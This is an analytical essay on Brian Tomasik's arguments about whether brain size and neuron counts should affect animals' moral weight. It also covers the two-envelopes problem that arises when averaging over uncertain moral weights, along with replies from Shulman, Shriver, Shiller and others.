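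A more direct argument for size is that bigger brains do more at once. Humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents. Human "hedonic hotspots", small regions that amplify pleasure, are also about a thousand times larger, at a cubic centimetre compared with a cubic millimetre. Tomasik says that if the processes that make up pleasure matter, then in a sense they "happen more" in the bigger brain.

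### Harry, Sam and the branch predictor

Tomasik's most developed argument for equality starts from how things seem to the animal itself. Harry, a human, is doing jumping jacks to music when his knee begins to hurt. He has 500 neurons signalling pain and 500 messages of enjoyment, and he wonders whether to stop. When the pain signals fall to 50, he decides his knee is fine. Sam, a snail, is moving towards something that attracts him, with five messages of enjoyment, when an experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals. Sam recoils at once. Fifty pain signals, which Harry barely noticed, are among the worst Sam can remember.

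Carl Shulman replied that absolute strength matters too. If all of Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, he could still make his choices and would lose only the finer gradations, but he would remember his earlier experiences as stronger and richer. Tomasik answered that Sam would report the same thing if his signals became ten times weaker, so the comparison works only within one animal. This is a good reason not to conclude that Harry's pains are bigger than Sam's. But it doesn't defend the idea that only proportions matter, because the proportions in Harry's brain stay the same while his experience, by his own account, gets weaker.

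Tomasik's 2009 post also borrows an argument about evolution from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Strong feelings use energy, so evolution should give animals only as much feeling as they need to act. A big animal and a small one both have to eat, mate and avoid predators, and it is hard to see why the big one would need stronger feelings to do so. Perhaps an animal with more options needs more levels of pleasure and pain to choose among them. Adam Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, points out that the new levels could fit between the existing extremes or could push the extremes further apart. The big animal's worst pain would be worse only if the extremes moved apart, and Shriver sees no particular reason to think they do.

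Another objection is the argument from marginal cases, which philosophers usually use against giving humans special status. If bigger brains count for more, men count slightly more than women, and people with intellectual disabilities may count for less. A defender of size weighting can reply that treating people as equals prevents great harm, whatever their true weights. Tomasik partly accepts the implication. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he guesses that the intrinsic value of people's experiences may differ, probably by less than 5 to 10%, and that we are probably right not to make pronouncements about it. So only people who think human equality is more than a useful rule will find the argument persuasive.

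If each organism is an agent whose successes and failures count equally, very simple agents are a problem. A branch predictor is a circuit in a processor that guesses which instructions a program will need next. It can only succeed or fail, so a wrong guess is in a sense the worst thing that can happen to it. Equality weighting would treat that failure as being as bad as a zebra being torn apart while conscious. Equality could apply only above a minimum complexity, but Tomasik dislikes the absurd cases this creates at the boundary and prefers weight to vary continuously with complexity.

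He also mentions that the circuit's goal could be to minimise delay, in which case an ordinary wrong guess is a small setback, because the delay could have been far longer. How badly a simple system is doing by its own standards depends on which goal we attribute to it, and this weakens both the reductio and the view it targets. Tomasik already needs a curve that drops steeply somewhere below insects to give electrons almost no weight. Such a curve could also give these circuits negligible weight while still giving animals nearly equal weight.

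### Why small brains may matter more per neuron

Tomasik favours sublinear weighting, in which moral weight grows more slowly than the number of neurons. One of his reasons is that much of a big brain may have little to do with suffering, and he conjectures that bees devote a larger share of their neurons to pain than humans do. His figures for pleasure don't support this. Pleasure hotspots and the total number of neurons are both about a thousand times larger in humans than in rodents, which suggests that the share of neurons devoted to pleasure is roughly the same. Insects may be different, but he offers no measurements of their pain circuits.

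Tomasik has better evidence for redundancy in big brains. The biologists Chittka and Niven, whom he quotes, argue that bigger bodies need bigger neurons and that bigger brains repeat the same circuits many times. The repetition gives an animal sharper senses and more memory but probably few new kinds of behaviour. Tomasik compares a bee's brain to hearing-aid software, which has to run on very little hardware, and small brains to startups, where each employee plays a bigger part than in a large corporation.

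Tomasik also cites counts of distinct behaviours, but only as a hint that consciousness grows less than proportionally with brain size. Researchers have listed 59 behaviours for honeybee workers, 22 for moose, 44 for De Brazza monkeys and 123 for bottlenose dolphins. These counts depend on how finely an observer divides behaviour (removing dead bees from the hive and biting an intruder count as two, for example), and behaviour may be a poor guide to what an animal feels.

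One could argue instead that a human outweighs an insect by much more than the ratio of their neurons. By Metcalfe's law, the value of a telecommunications network grows with the square of the number of users, and brains might work the same way. But as Tomasik points out, a human neuron connects to only about 7,000 others on average, so the brain is nowhere near having every possible connection.

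### A formula for moral weight

As a "quick-and-dirty" approximation, Tomasik suggests that a brain with n neurons has

weight = n^α, where 0 < α < 1

A human has about 10^5 times as many neurons as a cockroach, and Tomasik feels that the human matters at most 10^2 times as much. He therefore proposes raising neuron count to the power α = 2/5, since (10^5)^(2/5) = 10^2. The neuron ratio comes from biology, but the limit of 100 is an intuition, so the formula applies that intuition to other animals and can't be evidence for it.

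The result depends heavily on the exponent. Tomasik gives figures of 100 billion neurons for a human and 950,000 for a bee. Under equality weighting, one human's suffering counts as much as comparable suffering in one bee. At α = 2/5 it counts as much as that of about 102 bees, under a square-root rule about 324, and under linear weighting about 105,263.

The formula doesn't fit all of Tomasik's other guesses. He has suggested that a chicken's moral weight is within a factor of 4 of a human's. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, estimates that a human has 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, and 390^(2/5) is about 11. An exponent of 0.23 would lower this to 4, but it would also make a human worth only about 15 cockroaches. Tomasik made these numbers up, so they shouldn't be expected to agree exactly. Still, his concern seems to fall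 gently from humans to chickens and then more steeply towards insects, which a single exponent can't reproduce.

Dividing a brain shows another limit of this weighting. At α = 2/5, two half-brains together count for 2 × (1/2)^(2/5), or about 1.5 times as much as the whole, which fits Tomasik's intuition about the mad scientist. But each further division raises the total again. If the scientist separated all 10^11 neurons, together they would count for about four million times as much as the whole brain. Tomasik has granted that most people would probably think a brain reduced to single neurons less important, and he defends neuron counts only as a crude approximation for typical animals.

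### One injury and a whole life

Tomasik thinks an animal's total suffering over its life is closer to proportional to its brain size than its suffering from a single injury is. When a rat hurts itself, many small circuits in its brain keep passing along information as usual, whereas an injury to an insect may occupy most of the insect's brain.

Tomasik imagines a human brain as a million "insects" of 100,000 neurons each. At an ordinary moment, 100,000 of them are suffering, and a punch in the face adds another 100,000. Because 100,000 = (10^6)^(5/6), he suggests that the suffering from an injury grows as the 5/6 power of brain size.

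For a whole life, Tomasik also counts ordinary suffering. Over ten minutes, the 100,000 suffering "insects" in a human brain add up to a million insect-minutes of suffering. A real insect that suffers for one of those ten minutes adds up to one insect-minute. The human total is a million times as large, which matches the ratio of neurons.

The exponent of 5/6 doesn't follow from the example. The punch adds 100,000 out of a million, which fits a 5/6 power but fits equally well with a rule that an injury always affects an extra tenth of the brain. Under that rule, suffering would grow linearly, so a brain ten times as big would suffer ten times as much. To get 5/6, the affected share has to shrink as brains grow, from about 32% in a brain of a thousand units to 10% in a brain of a million.

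Tomasik may be assuming that an injury takes over a real insect's whole brain. If the insect normally suffers a tenth of the time, the injury adds 0.9 of a unit. A power curve through the insect and the human would then have an exponent of about 0.84, close to his figure. But both points are invented, and he says the examples are contrived.

His linear result for lifetimes also treats each "insect" in the brain as equal to a real one, but he cares more about a real insect because it is more autonomous and has more abilities of its own. At α = 2/5, his formula counts a human as about 250 insects if the human has a million times as many neurons as an insect. To agree with that, he would have to value each "insect" in the brain at only about 1/4,000 of a real one.

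### What counts as size in a machine

Tomasik's intuition that the Lego computer matters about as much as its nanoscale counterpart suggests that he cares about the size of the algorithm. One could object that the Lego contains enough matter to make millions of nanocomputers, but he replies that this is only what the matter could become. A universe where one tiny creature stubs its toe could in principle be rearranged into vast numbers of such creatures, but that doesn't make the one stubbed toe a catastrophe.

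If we weight brains by how many steps their algorithms take, a brain with a far less efficient algorithm counts for more than another brain with the same abilities. Tomasik doesn't think it should, at least not in direct proportion. He made a similar point in 2009 about programs that compute factorials. Some are longer and slower than others, but each either computes the factorial or doesn't.

Shriver raises the same problem with an example about neurons. He takes a small network and replaces one connection with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input as it did before, so it is hard to believe that it has 62.5% more moral weight. Shriver acknowledges that real brains tend to eliminate such useless neurons. The example supports Tomasik's claim that redundancy lowers the weight of each neuron.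 It also shows why Tomasik has no neutral measure of size, since nobody can subtract the redundant parts of a brain without first deciding which of its operations matter.

### The case against counting neurons

Rethink Priorities lists Tomasik among the writers who have suggested neuron counts as a rough proxy for moral weight. He does use them, but he rejects linear weighting, which most of Rethink Priorities' criticism addresses.

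The most telling evidence in Shriver's Rethink Priorities report comes from studies of human pain. Some link greater pain sensitivity to a thicker cortex in certain regions, but chronic pain is more often associated with a loss of volume in pain-related regions. In 2013, researchers trained a program to recognise acute physical pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy, and it relied on decreased activity in some regions as well as increased activity in others. Shriver concludes that what neurons are doing matters far more than how many there are.

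This weakens Tomasik's argument from parallel operations if he means that more active neurons produce a stronger pain. It does less to weaken the claim that bigger brains matter more, because the studies compare people, whose brains are all of similar size, and mice and bees can't rate their pain for comparison. Tomasik's claim is also partly that he cares more when more of the relevant processing takes place, which is a preference that brain scans can't refute.

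The report supports Tomasik's case for small brains. Bees can recognise objects across different senses, and they play. Short distances between neurons also let signals arrive sooner, which can favour a small brain. But the same evidence counts against his formula, n^α, because anyone who thinks these abilities matter can test an animal for them directly. Rethink Priorities would use neuron counts as one part of a combined score, and Shriver would leave room for the possibility that all sentient animals count equally. Tomasik's willingness to care about both size and individuality is closer to these views than his formula is.

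Shulman looked at what different formulas imply. He had heard people propose the square root or the logarithm of neural capacity, usually to give cows and pigs modestly more weight than chickens. He assumed 100,000 neurons for an insect, 200 million for a chicken and 3 billion for a cow. The table applies these figures to his three rules and to Tomasik's exponent.

| Rule | Insects equal to one chicken | Insects equal to one cow |
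|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Square root | 45 | 173 |
| α = 2/5 | 21 | 62 |
| Logarithm | 1.7 | 1.9 |

There are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal. Shulman therefore argued that, under all three of his rules, farming's effects on wild insects deserve more attention than its effects on farmed animals, even after discounting for the chance that insects can't suffer. People who find that unacceptable have to change their weights or their priorities. Tomasik has less to change, since he already worries about wild insects. For one chicken to outweigh 200,000 insects, α would have to be above about 1.6, four times his figure.

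Animals even smaller than insects might dominate. Tomasik points out that nematodes, which are tiny worms, may have about as many neurons in total as insects do. One species has 302 neurons, and there are 1,000 to 10,000 nematodes for every insect. Under linear weighting, the two groups would matter about equally. At α = 2/5, each worm would count for about a tenth of an insect, and all nematodes together would count for 100 to 1,000 times as much as all insects. Requiring a minimum complexity could exclude the worms, but it would bring back the sharp boundary that Tomasik disliked in the case of the branch predictor.

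## Why uncertain weights cannot simply be averaged

Tomasik was undecided about brain size, and in a May 2009 forum post on sentience and brain size he tried giving each view a probability and taking an average. He considered that insects might suffer a thousandth as intensely as humans, then supposed there was a 0.2 chance that they suffer at least half as intensely. He multiplied 0.2 by one half and called the result, 0.1, "an upper bound" on the expected ratio of insect to human suffering. It is actually a lower bound, because the ratio could be higher than one half and the remaining 0.8 of probability can only add to the total. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, which depends only on the expected ratio being large.

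He assumed that there are 10^18 insects and a 0.1 chance that they can suffer at all. Insects then count for as much as 10^14 humans at a ratio of 0.001, and 10^16 at a ratio of 0.1. A one-in-five chance therefore makes insects a hundred times more important.

At the time, Tomasik treated the ratio as an unknown fact. If there is such a fact, averaging over the possible values is the ordinary way to handle uncertainty about it. In a note he added in 2012, he says he wrote the post when he was still "confused about consciousness".

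### Two elephants and a human

The problem came up in July 2009, when Tomasik proposed measuring every animal's intensity of feeling against a human's. If consciousness is all or nothing, a chicken's intensity is 1, the same as a human's. If intensity varies with brain size, a chicken's might be 0.1. The world then contains more feeling if consciousness is all or nothing, which seems a reason to act as though it is. Another forum member, DanielLC, measured everything against an insect instead. A chicken's intensity is then 1 if consciousness is all or nothing and 10 if intensity varies with brain size, so the world contains more feeling in the second case. Tomasik first replied that one could pick either unit and carry on, but two hours later he wrote "you're right!" and said he was stumped.

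In 2013, Carl Shulman pointed out to Tomasik that this resembles the two-envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours holds x, the other seems equally likely to hold x/2 or 2x, which averages 1.25x, so it seems you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is that x stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, swapping either gains you $10 or loses you $10.

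Tomasik's essay on the two-envelopes problem uses animals instead of money. In his example, two elephants and a human are about to feel pain, and you can spare either the human or both elephants. You think equality weighting and linear size weighting are equally likely to be right, and an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human.

| View (50% each) | Value of sparing the elephants, if sparing the human is 1 | Value of sparing the human, if sparing the elephants is 1 |
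|---|---|---|
| Equality weighting | 2 | 1/2 |
| Linear size weighting | 1/2 | 2 |
| Average | 5/4 | 5/4 |

The elephants count for more than the human, by 5/4 to 1, when the human is the unit, but using the elephants as the unit reverses the result, so that the human counts for more by the same ratio.

Tomasik says his figure of 23 billion neurons for an elephant is outdated. A better estimate is 257 billion, although 98% of those are in the cerebellum and may count for less. If all the neurons counted equally, an elephant would count about three times as much as a human, and both views would favour the elephants. He keeps the old figure because the example only works if the views disagree.

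### Factual and moral uncertainty

Tomasik thinks the paradox disappears when the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose you have decided to value outcomes by how many neurons fire per second in the brain's hedonic hotspots. You then have one utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Scientists have measured a happy human, who scores 1. They know less about elephants, and two happy elephants are equally likely to score 1/2 or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, so you should prefer to create them. Choosing them gains 1 if they score 2 and loses only 1/2 if they score 1/2. The human is also equally likely to be worth half or twice as much as the elephants, but those ratios leave out the sizes of the gain and the loss.

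Now suppose you know all the facts about both brains but can't decide between two utility functions:

f₁(human) = 1, f₁(two elephants) = 1/2

f₂(human) = 1, f₂(two elephants) = 2

The average again favours the elephants by 1.25 to 1. But a utility function only determines which choices are better, so multiplying all its values by 1,000 leaves its recommendations unchanged. If we do this to f₁, the averages become

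human: ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1 = 500.5

two elephants: ½ × 500 + ½ × 2 = 251

The result now favors the human, although neither view has changed. A much smaller factor would also reverse the result, as long as it is above 2. Tomasik sees no right factor, and he compares the difficulty to asking how many stubbed toes are as bad as a lie when one moral theory counts only suffering and another forbids lying.

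Tomasik doesn't believe in moral truth, but the probabilities can describe which view he would hold after learning and thinking more. There may be a fact about that, but assigning probabilities to the two views doesn't provide a common unit for comparing what is at stake under each.

In Tomasik's main example, you are equally inclined to give a chicken 2/3 of a human's weight and 1/10 of it. The average is about 0.38. But if the chicken is the unit, a human is worth either 1.5 or 10 chickens. The average is then 5.75, which makes a chicken worth only about 0.17 of a human. Tomasik tells readers not to take such averages, or at least to remember that they depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

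The gap can be far wider. In 2012, a forum member called Jonatas gave a 95% probability to the view that feeling is proportional to the number of cortical neurons, and 5% to the view that brain size makes no difference. He thought humans had 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice, and concluded that a mouse's bad feelings count for about 1/20 of a human's. Nearly all of that 1/20 comes from the view he considered very improbable. If he had used the mouse as the unit, the same probabilities would have made a human count for about 2,700 mice. Tomasik, who had conceded DanielLC's point three years earlier, called the estimates "fascinating" but also told Jonatas that suffering has no true intensity for such estimates to measure.

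Tomasik can still average over uncertainty about facts. In the same exchange, he put the chance that insects have the structures needed for conscious pain at perhaps 40%. A fruit fly's expected weight is then 0.4 under equality weighting and 0.4 millionths under linear weighting. Each figure is valid within its own view, but he can't average the two.

The same distinction applies to electrons. Tomasik rejects the argument that we should act as though electrons matter because there would be vastly more suffering if they did. His reasons are that how much to care about electrons is partly a moral question and that the argument also works in reverse. His own argument from the number of electrons avoids this problem, because someone who has already settled on a tiny weight for each electron only has to multiply it by that number.

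### Alternatives to averaging

The zero-one rule puts rival views on a common scale by giving each view's best possible outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. In the elephant case, sparing the elephants scores 2/3 under equality weighting and 1/3 under size weighting. Sparing the human scores 1/3 and 2/3, so the rule ranks the two options equally. Tomasik doesn't accept the rule in general. If you were unsure whether only your own welfare mattered or that of all animals, the rule would probably favor selfishness, because it is much easier to bring your own life closer to its best than to do the same for every animal on Earth.

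He had objected to a similar proposal in 2009. In his example, someone does not know whether they live in a world of pinpricks and pleasant breezes or one where people are either in paradise or burning at the stake. Pressing a button would give two people a breeze in the mild world and burn one person in the extreme one. Rescaling the worlds to have equal stakes makes pressing the button look worthwhile, but only because it discards the real difference between a breeze and being burned.

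Tomasik prefers a moral parliament, a method that Open Philanthropy's notes from 2016 credit to Nick Bostrom. One faction in his mind gives chickens a weight of 2/3 and another gives them 1/10. The factions bargain over how to divide his resources, so one might fund work for chickens while the other funds work for people. This method doesn't require comparing one faction's values with the other's.

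A parliament also limits the influence of extreme views. If a brain's moral weight grew exponentially with its number of neurons, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would outweigh all other people combined. Even a small probability that this rule is correct could determine every decision if the weights were averaged, whereas its supporters would hold only a few seats in a parliament.

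The method suits a budget better than a single choice. Two equal factions can split a donation, but to choose between the human and the elephants they would have to draw lots, or one would have to give way in return for a later concession. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a bargaining theory for a philanthropist who is unsure which moral theory is right. They argue that no earlier account supports the intuition that she should divide her fortune in proportion to her confidence in each theory.

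Tomasik's other alternative is to stop treating size and individuality as rivals and value both. An organism with a brain of size s would then have the value

V(s) = f(s) + w

where f(s) is the value that depends on size and w is a fixed amount for being a whole organism. He compares this to the US Congress, where states have seats in the House according to population but two senators each. He suggests choosing w so that one human's suffering counts as much as that of perhaps thousands of insects.

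Tomasik himself objects that w far exceeds f(s) for small creatures. Suppose f(s) is the number of neurons, with 10^11 for a human and 10^5 for an insect. For a human to equal 5,000 insects, w must be about 20 million. An insect is then worth about 20.1 million, and a bacterium, which has no neurons, is worth 20 million. Tomasik thinks the two should not be nearly equal, and bacteria would dominate because they vastly outnumber insects. He finds sublinear weighting more plausible, at least above some minimum size.

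Valuing both also avoids the two-envelopes problem only for someone who has settled on w. Shulman proposed a similar sum in 2013, with one value for each organism and another for each small neural structure. He found that the total depends mostly on the number of neurons unless the value per organism is far larger than the value per structure. Tomasik answered that the value per organism should be larger by a factor of about the number of neurons in an average organism, or else neuron count would dominate "by fiat". They would have to agree on the ratio of the two values before the sum could settle their disagreement.

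### The defence of the Moral Weight Project

Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project averages over many models of how much different animals can feel, so Tomasik's argument seems to undermine it. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Derek Shiller (2024) agrees that averaging across moral theories can go wrong but denies that the project does this. The project assumes throughout that only pleasure and pain matter, and its models differ on how well traits such as brain size and aversive behaviour predict the intensity of an animal's feelings. A neuron count is therefore used as evidence of how much a chicken suffers.

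The project still needs a unit, so every model gives a human a value of 1 and non-existence a value of 0, which is enough to define a scale. Shiller appeals to introspection to justify fixing the human value. A pricked finger hurts the same amount whichever theory about neurons and pain is true. Only the elephants' value changes from one theory to another, so we should calculate in human units and spare the elephants. Calculating in elephant units repeats the mistake in the envelope problem, where x stood for different amounts.

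This answers Tomasik if there is a fact about how much a chicken suffers. Tomasik denies that there is such a fact and holds that we are only deciding how to classify the chicken's states. Shiller acknowledges that someone might take this position, but he regards it as an objection to the project's foundations rather than to its method.

Shiller suggests that different moral theories can share a scale if they value something for the same reasons. A theory that values only pleasure and one that also values autonomy can assign the same value to a given pleasure, and we can then measure autonomy against that pleasure. This is promising when one theory simply adds a value to the other. It is less helpful for brain size, because the two weightings count a human's pain as bad for different reasons. Equality weighting counts it as the suffering of one whole organism, while size weighting counts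 it as a large amount of neural activity.

### One's own pain as the unit

MichaelStJules's *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024) gives a more general argument for human units. We value our own experiences directly, before we have any theory of them. Learning that we have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion would not make a headache matter less. Rival theories of consciousness are explanations of the same headache, but they differ on which animals have anything like it. He compares this to someone who values water discovering that ice is water: they learn that there is more water, but the water they already had is worth the same.

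He applies this to an example from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. In human units, a chicken's expected worth is 0.5% of a human's, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. In chicken units, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so helping the people is better. MichaelStJules accepts only the first calculation, since we understand a chicken's suffering by comparing it with our own.

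Tomasik had tried this idea in July 2013, reasoning that as a human he could take the importance of his own experience as given. A forum member called utilitymonster replied that this was like opening your envelope and swapping because you know what is in it. An insect could argue the same way and reach the opposite conclusion. Tomasik agreed, but tried to save the idea by saying that human experience seemed less important than it might have been, as if he had found a small sum in his envelope. Finding a small sum can be a good reason to swap. In his example, the larger sum is equally likely to be anything up to $1,000. If you find about $300, there is a 2/3 chance that you hold the smaller sum, and swapping gives you $450 on average. But Shulman asked how he could tell that human experience was a small sum when he could only compare his experiences with one another, and Tomasik conceded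 the point.

Commenters on both 2024 posts raised the same difficulty with an example about aliens. A human and an alien, each unsure how the other's feelings compare with their own, could each conclude that the other matters more. Someone who didn't yet know which of the two they were would give something up to avoid this predictable disagreement. MichaelStJules accepts the result, arguing that the two have different evidence because neither can feel what the other feels, and that they can trade to avoid waste. Shiller adds that sensible expectations about the strength of feelings, formed before having any feelings, would not justify always favouring the other side whatever one then felt. Shiller is right, but nobody has such expectations to consult, as Shulman argued in 2013.

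MichaelStJules also limits his solution. People may be unsure how a pain compares with a frustrated preference, and either could serve as the unit, so the same problem arises within a single human life. For such cases, he recommends methods such as a moral parliament.

### Whether there is a fact to be uncertain about

Both replies treat much of the uncertainty about an animal's moral weight as uncertainty about how its experience compares with ours. If scientists had recorded what every neuron in a chicken's brain does, Shiller could still ask how much the chicken's pain hurts, but Tomasik thinks we would have nothing further to discover and would only have to decide how much to care. In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, he calls the amount of conscious emotion "a normatively laden metric that we decide upon". He can still average over possible answers to factual questions, such as whether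 insects model their own reactions to harm, but it is a moral question whether a thousand times as much processing deserves a thousand times as much concern.

MichaelStJules's argument still has some force. If Tomasik moved from equality weighting to size weighting, he probably wouldn't feel that his own headaches had become more important. That makes it natural to give a human the same value under both views, and his account allows this. But doing so would be another moral choice, and it can greatly change the result. Suppose someone is 99% confident in linear weighting, under which an insect is worth a millionth of a human, and gives equality the remaining 1%. That 1% makes insects about ten thousand times more important than linear weighting alone would if value is measured in human units, but about 1% more important if it is measured in insect units.
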